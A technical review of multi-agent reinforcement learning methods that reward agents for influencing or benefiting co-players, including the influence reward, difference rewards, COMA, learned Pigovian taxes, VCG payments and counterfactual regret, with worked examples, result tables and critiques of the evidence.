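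Agents trained this way used symbols that matched their own actions more consistently. In the baseline, where the symbol policy learned from extrinsic reward, speakers and listeners showed almost no sign of coordinating. Even the influence agents coordinated only in bursts, with influence above its average in fewer than 10% of steps.

Both experiments needed access to co-players' policies, which independent agents would not have. The third experiment removed this requirement by giving each agent a *model of other agents*, an extra part of its network that predicts every co-player's next action from everyone's current actions and the agent's own view. The model learns from the actions co-players take. To compute its influence, the agent feeds counterfactual actions into the model and compares the predictions.

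The response now comes one step after the action, so the model must also learn how the game changes in between. Its predictions are worse for co-players out of sight, and Jaques and colleagues counted influence only on visible ones. They acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together. The training data contain few examples of what follows a rare action, but the formula rewards rare actions most, so an agent could earn reward for influence that the model predicts by mistake.

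The supplement to the paper gives the final collective rewards, alongside the scores that Hughes and colleagues had reported for inequity aversion:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods beat plain A3C in both games, but none beats inequity aversion in both. Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents exceeded the earlier best scores of 275 and 750, which is true only if one picks a different version for each game. The version that models other agents is arguably the most realistic, since it doesn't need access to their rewards or policies, but it scored well below 750 in Harvest.

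The Harvest scores also exclude runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples. These runs have misleadingly high totals because the patches last longer when one fewer agent picks from them. Excluding them is reasonable, and Hughes and colleagues had done the same, but the averages therefore describe successful rather than typical training. The influence agents still outperformed the baselines when the researchers included the five best settings for each method, and when they multiplied the group's reward by a measure of how equally agents shared it.

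For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained prosocial agents, which added 0.85 times their co-players' total reward to their own. These agents raised the group's reward in both games but did poorly on equality. In Cleanup, every setting that brought the group more than 20 points left at least one agent with a score of zero or below.

### Why influence need not be cooperative

A co-player may change its behaviour because the agent has given it useful information or because the agent has made its situation worse. In Harvest, an agent can draw a neighbour towards a full patch by moving that way, or drive it off by threatening it with the fining beam. If both acts change the neighbour's action probabilities equally, they earn the same influence reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise describes the influence reward as given for any effect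 on others' actions, whoever benefits, and proposes agents that seek control over their own future instead.

The measure also covers only the co-player's next action. Cleaning changes what co-players do mainly once apples have grown, which may be many steps later. An agent can still learn to create situations where it will have influence, because its return includes later influence rewards. But none of those rewards measures how much the cleaning caused co-players to go to the field later. The measured influence is also zero when a co-player cannot react, however badly the agent's action hurts that co-player.

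Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that whether cooperation follows may depend on the game and on the weight given to influence. One of their ideas for future work is to simulate how an action affects a co-player's value function. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) are more critical in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. They argue that KL divergence measures the size of a change in behaviour but not the kind of change, so the reward has limited use for encouraging cooperation.

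In a small additional test by Jaques and colleagues, one agent starts inside a closed box, and another can open the box or eat apples, which never run out. Plain A3C agents never opened it. Influence agents opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward jumped when they did. This is weak evidence of kindness. The agent gives up almost no reward by opening the box, so the game is not a social dilemma, and shutting a free co-player in could have produced a similar jump if the game had allowed it. The influence reward may slightly favour release, since an agent can keep influencing a co-player that is free to move, but this is far from rewarding the agent for the co-player's welfare.

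### Whether messages avoid the problem

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer. A symbol doesn't block a path or take an apple, so the listener is free to ignore it. The listener's acting policy also learns only from extrinsic reward. It should therefore learn to respond to a symbol only if responding helps it earn more reward, so a speaker can gain influence only by sending useful information.

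Their evidence is that the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation between being influenced and individual reward was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument but doesn't show that the messages caused the higher rewards. Some settings produce better learners, which may both collect more apples and make better use of messages. In Cleanup, a group that keeps the river clean also has more apples to send messages about.

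Jaques and colleagues point out that this argument depends on their agents meeting repeatedly, so that a speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence as they learn to ignore it. Nothing guarantees this in a single encounter. Even with repeated encounters, a listener needs messages to be useful only on average, so a speaker could lie occasionally and still have influence.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an influence reward for language models playing deception games, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile side (the wolves in Werewolf) and the rest try to vote them out. A model earns the reward when its message moves the other players' later actions in the direction it intended. A good player earns it by getting others to vote against a wolf, and a wolf earns it by making good players suspect each other.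 Unlike the KL version, this reward depends on the direction of the influence, but the speaker's side determines that direction, and listeners can lose by following it.

Honest messages can also harm the group. Suppose an agent in Harvest tells a selfish neighbour where to find the last apple in a patch. The neighbour gains by eating it, but the patch never regrows. The message meets Jaques and colleagues' condition because it gives the listener useful information, but everyone else would have been better off without it. This evidently was not the main effect in their Harvest experiment, where messages raised the group's reward. Still, the argument supports only the claim that influential messages tend to help the listener, which is weaker than the claim that they bring cooperation.

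### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Other researchers can test the influence reward themselves because Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released open-source versions of Cleanup and Harvest, with code for training five agents that use the model of other agents. However, the project's documentation shows results only for PPO, another standard learning algorithm, without any tuning. It describes A3C, the algorithm behind the original results, as untested, so the release does not include a replication of those results.

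In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Heemskerk (2020) tried to speed up learning in both games by combining curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards that includes influence. Using PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the outcome, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the training settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues reported the best settings from a search. The thesis is therefore weak evidence against the influence reward, but it suggests that the gains don't automatically carry over to another algorithm.

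*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) used the influence reward as a baseline in Cleanup and Harvest, with five seeds. According to the paper, earlier work on this reward showed that agents can learn to cooperate by influencing each other, but only with a lot of training. The paper gives the usual requirement as 100 million samples, a figure from Jaques and colleagues, compared with about 5 million for its own method, in which agents learn to reward and punish one another. This comparison is more informative about training speed than about how well influence agents eventually perform.

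Later work still cites the original result. For example, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists a taste for social influence among the motivations that lead to cooperation in Cleanup. But these citations don't test the result again, and the evidence for the influence reward in social dilemmas still comes mostly from the 2018 experiments.

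### Looking further ahead and filtering by benefit

Research on influence has since moved towards teams that share a single reward. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix two of the weaknesses described above, that influence can take several steps to appear and that strong influence can do harm. Its example is a team of predators chasing prey. One predator may give way to another, which has no immediate effect but leaves the second better placed to catch the prey a few steps later. Or it may cut across its teammate's route, which greatly changes the teammate's behaviour and lets the prey escape.

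Instead of action probabilities, MAGIC compares the situations that teammates end up in. During training, a learned model of the game predicts what happens after the agent's real action and after each of K alternatives. Everyone else's first action stays the same. From then on, all agents follow their current policies inside the model, so the effects of the first action can spread. The method then measures how different each teammate's position, speed, health or other features would be:

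$$\tilde c_i = \frac{1}{H\,K\,(N-1)}\,\sum_{h,\,k,\,j\neq i}\big\|x_{j,h}^{\text{actual}} - x_{j,h}^{(k)}\big\|$$

Here x_{j,h} is teammate j's features h steps ahead, and H is the number of steps predicted. The main experiments used H = 3 and K = 64. Yu and colleagues prove that when an action changes nothing at the next step but matters later, a one-step score is zero, while a score that covers enough steps is positive. This follows almost directly from the formula, but the situation does occur when one predator gives way to another.

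The difference in features still has no sign, so MAGIC multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's *advantage*. The advantage is how much better a step turned out than the value function had predicted:

$$A = r_{\text{team}} + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The gate is about 0.5 for an average step, 0.73 for a step one standard deviation better, and 0.27 for a step one standard deviation worse. It therefore reduces the reward for harmful influence but never turns it into a penalty. The whole team also shares the same gate, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still earn a large reward if another agent does well at that moment.

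Yu and colleagues tested the method in small pursuit and navigation games and in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Removing each part in turn shows that both contribute:

| Version | Predator Prey, final return | StarCraft, mean win rate on three maps |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps ahead, with gate | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Three steps ahead, no gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| One step ahead, with gate | 41.8 | 82.5% |
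| No influence reward | 34.1 | 75.6% |

They also tried a separate gate for each agent, which compares the team's expected return after the agent's actual action with its average over the agent's alternative actions. This should be better at identifying which agent was responsible, but it scored 55.9 in Predator Prey, slightly lower than the shared gate.

The same experiments independently tested the 2018 influence reward, though not in a social dilemma. Agents trained with it scored 42.9 in Predator Prey, clearly above the 34.1 of agents without it, but it made little difference in a navigation task (−23.9 against −24.5). These results support the idea that influence can help agents coordinate when they already share a goal.

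Predicting further ahead stops helping once the model's errors build up. On the three StarCraft maps, the win rate peaked when the model predicted three steps ahead and fell to 74.7% at eight steps and 68.2% at ten, which is worse than using no influence reward. By ten steps, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones. A thinned patch in Harvest takes about 200 steps to regrow, far longer than the range over which these predictions were reliable.

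The gate would be even harder to apply in a social dilemma, because it needs a single return that all the agents share. Using the group's total reward would require access to everyone's rewards, which the original influence reward was designed to avoid. Using the agent's own return would favour any influence that increases that return, including driving its co-players away from the apples.

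## Measuring an action's effect on others' rewards against an alternative

A *counterfactual effect* is the difference between the reward a co-player receives and what it would have received if the agent had acted differently. Unlike prosocial reward, it excludes what the co-player would have received anyway, and unlike the influence reward, it distinguishes help from harm.

Acting "differently" can mean several things, so someone has to choose the reference outcome, or *baseline*, that determines whether an action counts as help or harm.

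### One action and three baselines

Suppose an agent can ignore a co-player, help it a little or help it a lot. The co-player's reward would be 0, 2 or 5, respectively. Helping takes time, so the agent's own reward would be 6, 5 or 1. The agent chooses to help a little.

Compared with doing nothing, which here means ignoring the co-player, the action's effect is 2 − 0 = +2. Compared with the average over the three actions, which is about 2.33, the effect is about −0.33. Compared with the action that is best for the co-player, it is 2 − 5 = −3.

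In general, the effect of agent i's action on co-player j is

$$\Delta_{ij}(a_i) = Q_j(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - b_j(s, a_{-i})$$

where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, which stay fixed in the comparison, and b_j is the baseline. Using the reward r_j in place of the Q-function restricts the measure to immediate effects. The three baselines are

$$Q_j(s, a_i^0, a_{-i}), \qquad \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\,Q_j(s, a', a_{-i}), \qquad \max_{a'} Q_j(s, a', a_{-i})$$

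with a⁰ as the "do nothing" action.

None of these alternatives is neutral. Doing nothing is often hard to define, which *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) gives as a reason to avoid a fixed default action. Comparing an action with doing nothing can also miss the harm caused by inaction. If the only cleaner in Cleanup stops cleaning, its measured effect is zero, however many apples the others lose.

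The average depends on how often the agent takes each action. It is 2.33 if the three actions are equally likely, but 4.2 if the agent helps a lot 80% of the time and does each of the other two 10% of the time. In the second case, helping a little counts as −2.2. If the comparison is with the best action instead, anything less than the most possible good counts as a loss to the co-player. Counterfactual regret, which a 2026 method uses as its training signal, is based on this comparison.

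### In a single step, the baseline doesn't change the best action

Suppose the agent values the co-player's reward as much as its own. Adding the effect to its own reward gives:

| Action | Agent gets | Co-player gets | Agent's reward plus effect, against nothing | Against the average | Against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Help a little | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4.67 | 2 |
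| Help a lot | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 1 |

A selfish agent would ignore the co-player. When the effect on the co-player's reward is included, helping a little scores 1 more than the next-best action in every column, because each baseline subtracts the same number from all three rows. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) states that a baseline can be anything that doesn't depend on the agent's action.

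The main reason to subtract a baseline is to remove the influence of luck. If the co-player finds 10 extra apples elsewhere, its reward and all three baselines rise by 10, so the measured effect stays the same.

Comparing an action's outcome with an alternative works only if both outcomes are computed with the same random events. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested this in a simulator where eight agents fight a spreading fire. The simulator can rerun any step with a different action and exactly the same random events. When the two runs of a step used separate random events, the variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger, and 46.9% of the measurements were negative, even though fighting the fire could never increase burning in that step.

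The level of the baseline also affects how noisy the updates are. Suppose an agent starts with equal preferences for the three actions and learns by the standard policy-gradient rule, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the score that followed it. If the score counts only the co-player's reward, the variance of one update, summed over the three preferences, is 5.0 with the "nothing" baseline, 1.4 with the average and 6.1 with the best action. The "nothing" baseline is zero here, so comparing with the best action gives noisier updates than using no baseline.

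*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the baseline that minimizes variance. This baseline is a weighted average of the returns, giving more weight to actions that change the policy more. In this example, it is the plain average.

The baseline does change the best action if the designer treats gains and losses differently. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose a reward that discourages harm without encouraging help. When the agent finishes its task, it receives the others' expected future return, capped at what they could have expected in the initial state:

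$$\min\big(V_j(s'),\, V_j(s_0)\big)$$

With a cap of 0 in the example above, helping earns no credit, so the agent ignores its co-player. With a cap of 2 or 5, it helps a little. The baseline no longer cancels out, so it now determines how much the agent is obliged to do for others.

### Over many steps, it matters where the baseline enters

In a longer game, the agent's actions also affect which situations it faces, and the baseline differs between situations. Suppose the agent can enter one of three rooms, each of which gives the agent a reward of 5. In room A, the agent faces the choice above and helps the co-player a little. The co-player gets 3 in room B and 1 in room C, whatever the agent does there.

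| Room | Co-player's reward | Effect against nothing | Against the average | Against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2 | −0.33 | −3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prosocial agent chooses B, where the co-player is best off. An agent rewarded for its effect compared with doing nothing chooses A, because that is the only room where the co-player depends on it. With either of the other baselines, the agent avoids A and is indifferent between B and C, although the co-player gets twice as much in A as in C. An agent whose effect is measured against the best it could have done can improve its score by avoiding places where it could do much good.

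The cause is visible in the agent's return. If the training adds w times the effect to the reward at every step, the agent maximises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t} \;+\; w\sum_t \gamma^t r_{j,t} \;-\; w\sum_t \gamma^t\, b_j(s_t, a_{-i,t})$$

The last sum depends on the states that the agent visits, so it can change which states the agent seeks.

A baseline that enters only the policy update does not have this effect. The update then makes the agent's action more or less likely according to Q_i + w(Q_j − b_j), where Q_j adds up the co-player's later rewards with no baselines taken off them. When the agent chooses a room, Q_j is 2, 3 or 1, and room B wins. The baseline also has no effect on the average update. Foerster and colleagues prove this in a few lines, which for one state come down to

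$$\sum_{a} \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\; b \;=\; b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a) \;=\; b\,\nabla 1 \;=\; 0$$

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the policy. Probabilities add up to 1, so raising every action's score by the same amount favours no action on average.

A designer can add one kind of baseline to the reward without changing the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this holds for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. Any other addition may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

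Subtracting a baseline at each step without adding it back later is not of this form. But a designer could reward the agent with the co-player's advantage, r_j + γV_j(s′) − V_j(s). Over a whole episode, all the value terms cancel except the starting state's, so the agent pursues the same goal as a prosocial agent.

Rewards given only in certain states create a related problem. The agent in *Be Considerate* receives the others' expected return when it finishes, so if that return is negative, it may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if its own reward is negative at every step, later rewards are not discounted, and some policy is certain to reach a terminal state.

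### Difference rewards in teams

Researchers first developed these comparisons for teams that share a single score, where the problem is noise and not selfishness. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) defines the "wonderful life utility", the change in the team's score that would follow if an agent "had never existed". The more common name today is *difference reward*:

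$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i^0, a_{-i})$$

If G is the total of everyone's rewards, the difference reward D_i is the agent's effect on its own reward plus its effects on its co-players' rewards. The counterfactual effect includes only the effects on co-players' rewards.

In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert compared the "nothing" and average baselines with the raw team score. The task was to choose a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it. Agents that learned from the team's score struggled because every other agent's choice also affected that score. Agents with the average baseline did best, and with 1,000 agents they outperformed a simple search by a factor of up to 20.

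The average baseline is circular because it depends on the policy the agent is trying to improve. Foerster and colleagues avoid this in counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA) by using the baseline only in the policy update. A central *critic*, a network used only during training, estimates the team's return for each action an agent could take, given what its teammates did. The agent learns from the estimate for its chosen action minus the average estimate under its current policy.

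"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small StarCraft battles. On four maps, COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games. The same setup with an ordinary baseline, which doesn't single out the agent's action, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%.

Other difference methods do put the baseline in the reward. For example, *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) sums an agent's difference rewards over all later steps. Within a single step, whatever raises D_i also raises the team's reward, which is the usual argument for difference rewards. Over several steps, however, an agent could raise D_i by creating situations in which the team needs it. For instance, a firefighter rewarded at each step for the burning it prevents has some reason to keep a fire going.

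In Moghaddasi's simulator, agents trained on difference rewards from exact replays let less burn than agents trained on any other signal, despite this incentive. They put out one fire, chosen in advance, at step 69, while the same fire was still spreading at step 100 under the shared reward. The burn score below is each map cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

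| Training signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team's reward, shared by all | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replaying the step | 20.9% |
| COMA-style estimate from a learned critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed.

### Estimating an outcome that never happened

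The learned critic's poor result points to the main practical objection, which is that simulators that can rerun any moment are rare, and without one the agent needs a model of what would have happened. Moghaddasi checked the critics' estimates against replays that continued to the end of the episode. The critics' predictions explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

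The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before training. They assigned credit in many cases where no action made a difference in the replays. These errors probably arise because the critic is trained at each moment only on the result of the action the agent took, and has to infer the results of the other 19 from other moments. Most of the variation in return comes from how the fire spreads, so a critic can predict return well while being wrong about the small differences between actions.

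A limit on action scores had also stopped half of the policies trained on learned credit from changing, but removing the limit didn't help, so it doesn't seem to explain the result. The experiment used one task and one type of critic, and COMA did better in StarCraft. Still, the result shows that a method can predict a co-player's reward accurately without capturing how the agent affects it.

An agent's effect can also be measured by comparing the result with what happens when that agent is removed. Li and colleagues trained pairs of language models to solve mathematics problems, with one model writing out reasoning and the other giving the final answer. The reasoning model's credit is the pair's score minus the score when the other model answers alone. On a set of 500 problems, training with this credit beat training with a shared reward by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models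 tested with one training algorithm. With a different algorithm, one model did worse than with the shared reward (84.4% against 87%), and results on other problem sets were mixed. The method also used extra computation, so the comparison was not quite even.

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) explains why measuring an agent's effect by removing its findings can mislead. The agent that writes the final report then receives an unusual input and may compensate well or badly, so the measured difference partly reflects how it handles the missing findings.

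### The value of interaction

Difference rewards use a team's score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, apply the comparison to an individual co-player's expected return. Their *value of interaction* is the co-player's Q-value minus what that value would be with the agent's position and action averaged out. For agent i and co-player j, it comes to the average of

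$$r_j - \bar r_j + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{p(s_j' \mid s_j, a_j)}{p(s_j' \mid s, a)}\right) V_j(s')$$

The first part is the effect on the co-player's immediate reward, where r̄_j is the average reward. The fraction is the average probability of the co-player's next state divided by its probability given the agent's action. Suppose the agent stands on a switch that opens a door. The co-player is then certain to get through, compared with a 10% chance averaged over the agent's usual positions. The bracket is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent gets credit for about nine-tenths of the value of being on the other side. If the agent makes no difference to the co-player's next state, the bracket is zero.

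Wang and colleagues use this measure to help agents explore when rewards are rare. They include bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states in the values, and they make the measure part of the agent's reward to draw agents towards places where they can affect each other.

In one task, two agents earned a reward only if both got through a door that stayed open while someone stood on a switch. Agents trained with the value of interaction learned to get both through. Agents that added their partner's bonus and expected future value to their own reward did not, because those numbers also rose and fell with the partner's exploration. Agents trained with the 2018 influence reward also failed, even with a bonus for exploring.

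A second maze had three doors, only one of which led to a reward. Wang and colleagues compared the value of interaction with a measure of how much one agent changes another's movements, regardless of benefit. After 7,400 training updates, agents with that measure still treated all three doors alike, while the value of interaction singled out the useful one. This is good evidence for measuring benefit, not just influence. But the agents shared the game's reward, so the tasks were not social dilemmas. The training also needed access to each agent's rewards and value function.

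### A tax equal to the harm

Economists have long used a similar comparison for pollution. A factory that poisons a river harms people downstream, but the cost of that harm doesn't appear in the factory's accounts. Economists call this cost an *externality*. A *Pigovian tax*, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the factory for it, so that the factory pollutes only if the benefit exceeds the harm.

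Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, bring this idea to learning agents. They define an agent's externality as a shortfall from the best joint action a*, with everyone else playing their part in it:

$$E_i = Q(s, a^*) - Q(s, a^*_{-i}, a_i)$$

Here, Q is the group's expected total return. The paper's formula adds this amount to the agent's reward, but it must be subtracted to work as a tax.

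Even as a tax, the externality can be too small to deter defection. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator lowers the group's total from 6 to 5, so the externality is 1. A tax of 1 leaves the defector with 4, which is still more than the 3 it would get for cooperating. The co-player loses 3, and a tax of that size would leave the defector with only 2. The externality is smaller than this loss because the group's total includes the defector's own gain, which offsets part of the harm. Hua and colleagues show a Prisoner's Dilemma where their tax does make cooperation the better choice, but this doesn't hold for every set of payoffs.

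The training method learns the taxes instead of computing them from the formula. A central *tax planner* sees the whole map and every agent's actions and rewards. At each step it takes a share of each agent's reward and divides the proceeds among the agents as allowances, though it can save some for later. The planner learns to maximise the group's total reward, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance. According to one of the paper's theorems, the learned taxes match the ideal ones, but only "qualitatively" and only if one ignores how the agents influence each other.

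In Escape Room, agents trained with the planner reached the highest possible total reward with two and three agents, and finished in one step. The planner taxed the agent that went through the door and paid those at the lever. Selfish agents failed completely. Agents trained with Yang and colleagues' method, in which agents learn to reward each other, came close to that total but were less stable.

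In Cleanup with two agents, the planner's groups came close to the best possible total on maps of 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 squares. Inequity aversion did nearly as well on the small map but much worse on the larger one. Hua and colleagues then trained five agents on an 18 × 25 map, where their method beat selfish agents and two versions of the influence reward. In one episode, one agent cleaned full time and received large allowances, two split their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two only harvested and paid heavy taxes.

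These results show that learned taxes can produce a useful division of labour. They are weaker evidence that measuring externalities is what helped, because the planner had information that the competing methods lacked and trained directly on the group's total reward. Hua and colleagues did not compare the planner with a baseline in which every agent receives that total as a common reward.

A familiar objection to Pigovian taxes is that they need a central planner. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the authority must be able to price the harm fairly accurately and enforce payment. A cap-and-trade system needs less information because the authority issues a fixed number of permits to cause harm and agents set the price by trading them, though someone still has to choose the number of permits.

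### Charging agents for the loss their presence causes

A planner may also have to ask agents what they want, and a self-interested agent can lie. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is designed for this. Ng and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome.
2. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value.
3. Each agent pays the difference between the most that the others could have had together and what they get from the chosen outcome:

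$$p_i = \max_{o} W_{-i}(o) - W_{-i}(o^*)$$

Here W₋ᵢ(o) is the total value of outcome o to everyone except agent i, and o* is the chosen outcome.

The agent from the earlier example can ignore its co-player, help a little or help a lot. The agent values these outcomes at 6, 5 and 1, and the co-player values them at 0, 2 and 5. Helping a little has the highest total, 7, so the mechanism chooses it. If the mechanism ignored the agent's preferences, it would choose helping a lot, which is worth 5 to the co-player. The co-player gets 2 instead, so the agent pays 3, which is the co-player's shortfall against the action that is best for it.

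The agent ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. If it exaggerated how much it likes ignoring the co-player, it could get that outcome, but it would pay 5 and keep only 1. If it pretended to strongly prefer helping, it would pay nothing and again keep 1. The agent does best here by reporting its values truthfully, and Ng and colleagues state more generally that no agent can gain by misreporting its values, whatever the others report.

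A second-price auction follows the same rule. If three people bid 10, 7 and 4 for a painting, the highest bidder wins but pays 7, because without that bidder the painting would have gone to someone who values it at 7.

The payment goes to the mechanism, so the co-player still ends up with 2. The mechanism also needs every agent's value for every outcome. These values are easy to provide for one painting but hard for a game of a thousand steps, where an outcome is a whole sequence of events. Ng and colleagues extend the idea to reinforcement learning by having agents bid according to the future rewards they expect, but estimating those rewards well is again a problem.

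### Whether one agent's reward is comparable with another's

All these methods add or compare rewards across agents, which assumes that a unit of reward means the same to each of them. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 10 doesn't change which policy is best for it, so its behaviour does not reveal the scale. But the scale does affect how other agents act if they take its rewards into account. If the co-player's payoffs were 0, 20 and 50 instead of 0, 2 and 5, the agent in the example would help a lot. If they were 0, 0.2 and 0.5, it would ignore the co-player.

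Subtracting a baseline cancels any constant added to the co-player's rewards, but not a change in their scale. If a designer adds 100 to each reward, the outcome and the baseline both rise by 100, so the measured effect stays the same. Doubling each reward doubles the measured effect.

The difficulty doesn't show up in the test games, because an apple is worth 1 to everyone. VCG payments avoid it by expressing all values in money, although an agent with more money can then bid more for the same benefit. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have the designer give each agent a "caring coefficient" that sets how much its return counts. They also average over possible value functions to account for uncertainty about what others want, but the designer still has to choose each function's scale.

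## Counterfactual regret as a training signal

*Resolving Complex Social Dilemmas by Aligning Preferences with Counterfactual Regret*, a workshop paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trains agents to minimise *counterfactual regret*. This is how much better an agent's co-players would have done if it had taken the action that was best for them. The name is confusing because game theorists already use it for a player's regret about its own payoff, and minimising that kind of regret leads to defection.

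### Whose shortfall counts

Shi and colleagues define agent i's regret at one step as

$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{a'} \hat R_{-i}(o, a', a_{-i}) \;-\; \hat R_{-i}(o, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here o is what all the agents observe, a_i is the action agent i took, and a′ runs over every action it could have taken, including a_i. R̂₋ᵢ is the predicted total of the co-players' rewards at that step.

The shortfall is therefore summed over the co-players and excludes the agent's own reward. The comparison holds everyone else's actions fixed and covers only the current step.

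Both totals are predictions from a learned model, even though the co-players' actual rewards are available during training. Using the actual rewards for one total would make the comparison depend on luck again. If a co-player had a 50% chance of finding an apple whatever the agent did, the agent would appear to have reduced the co-player's reward by half an apple each time the co-player was unlucky.

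Regret is never negative, because the agent's actual action is one of the candidates. The agent trains on

$$r_i - \alpha\,\text{Regret}_i$$

so the signal can only take reward away. An agent that does the best possible thing for its co-players avoids the penalty but gets no bonus. (One of the paper's diagrams has the subtraction the wrong way round, which would reward the agent for holding back. The equations in the text are correct.)

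### Regret about one's own payoff

In the older sense, regret is how much better the player itself would have done with another action. The simplest algorithm that learns from it is *regret matching*. After each round, the player calculates how much more or less it would have earned from each alternative and adds these amounts to a running total for each action. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to their totals, treating negative totals as zero.

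*Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Lu and Yan, 2020) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A player that chose rock and lost to paper would have scored 1 more with paper and 2 more with scissors. In the next round, it plays scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3.

Suppose two regret-matching players both start by cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each gets 3 but would have got 5 by defecting, so defection has a regret of 2 and cooperation has 0. Both players therefore defect in the second round. They now get 1 each and would have got 0 by cooperating, so the total regret for cooperation falls to −1 while the total for defection stays at 2. The total for cooperation falls by another 1 every round after that, so neither player cooperates again. Their average regret shrinks towards zero, but each earns 1 per round instead of the 3 they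 got in the first.

Whatever its starting point, regret matching eventually stops cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation there is strictly dominated, meaning it does worse than defection whatever the other player does. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) proves that a class of learners including regret matching eventually stops playing any strictly dominated strategy.

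The table puts the two kinds of regret side by side.

| Agent's choice | Co-player's choice | Agent's payoff | Agent's regret about its own payoff | Co-player's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The first kind of regret is always zero when the agent defects, and the second is always zero when it cooperates. With α = 1, subtracting the co-player's shortfall leaves the agent with 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and with 0 and −3 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases. A regret-matching player that used these adjusted numbers as its payoffs would learn to cooperate without any change to its learning rule, so the two ideas can be combined.

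The word "counterfactual" entered the older usage through poker. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, wanted to apply regret matching to games with many decisions and hidden cards, where listing every complete strategy is impossible. Their method, *counterfactual regret minimization*, keeps separate totals for each *information set*, a group of situations that the player can't tell apart because they differ only in cards it hasn't seen. For player i, information set I and action a, the regret after T rounds is

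$$R_i^T(I,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{-i}^{t}(I)\,\Big[\,u_i(\sigma^t|_{I\to a},\, I) - u_i(\sigma^t, I)\Big]$$

The bracket is what player i would gain by always choosing a at this point instead of following its current strategy σ. The factor in front is the probability that the cards and the other players' choices would lead to this point if player i had tried to reach it, and the regret is called counterfactual because of this hypothetical. Suppose that probability is 0.1, calling a bet would bring 2 on average, and the player's current mix of calling and folding brings 0.5. The regret for not always calling is then 0.1 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.15. The payoff u_i is always the player's own.

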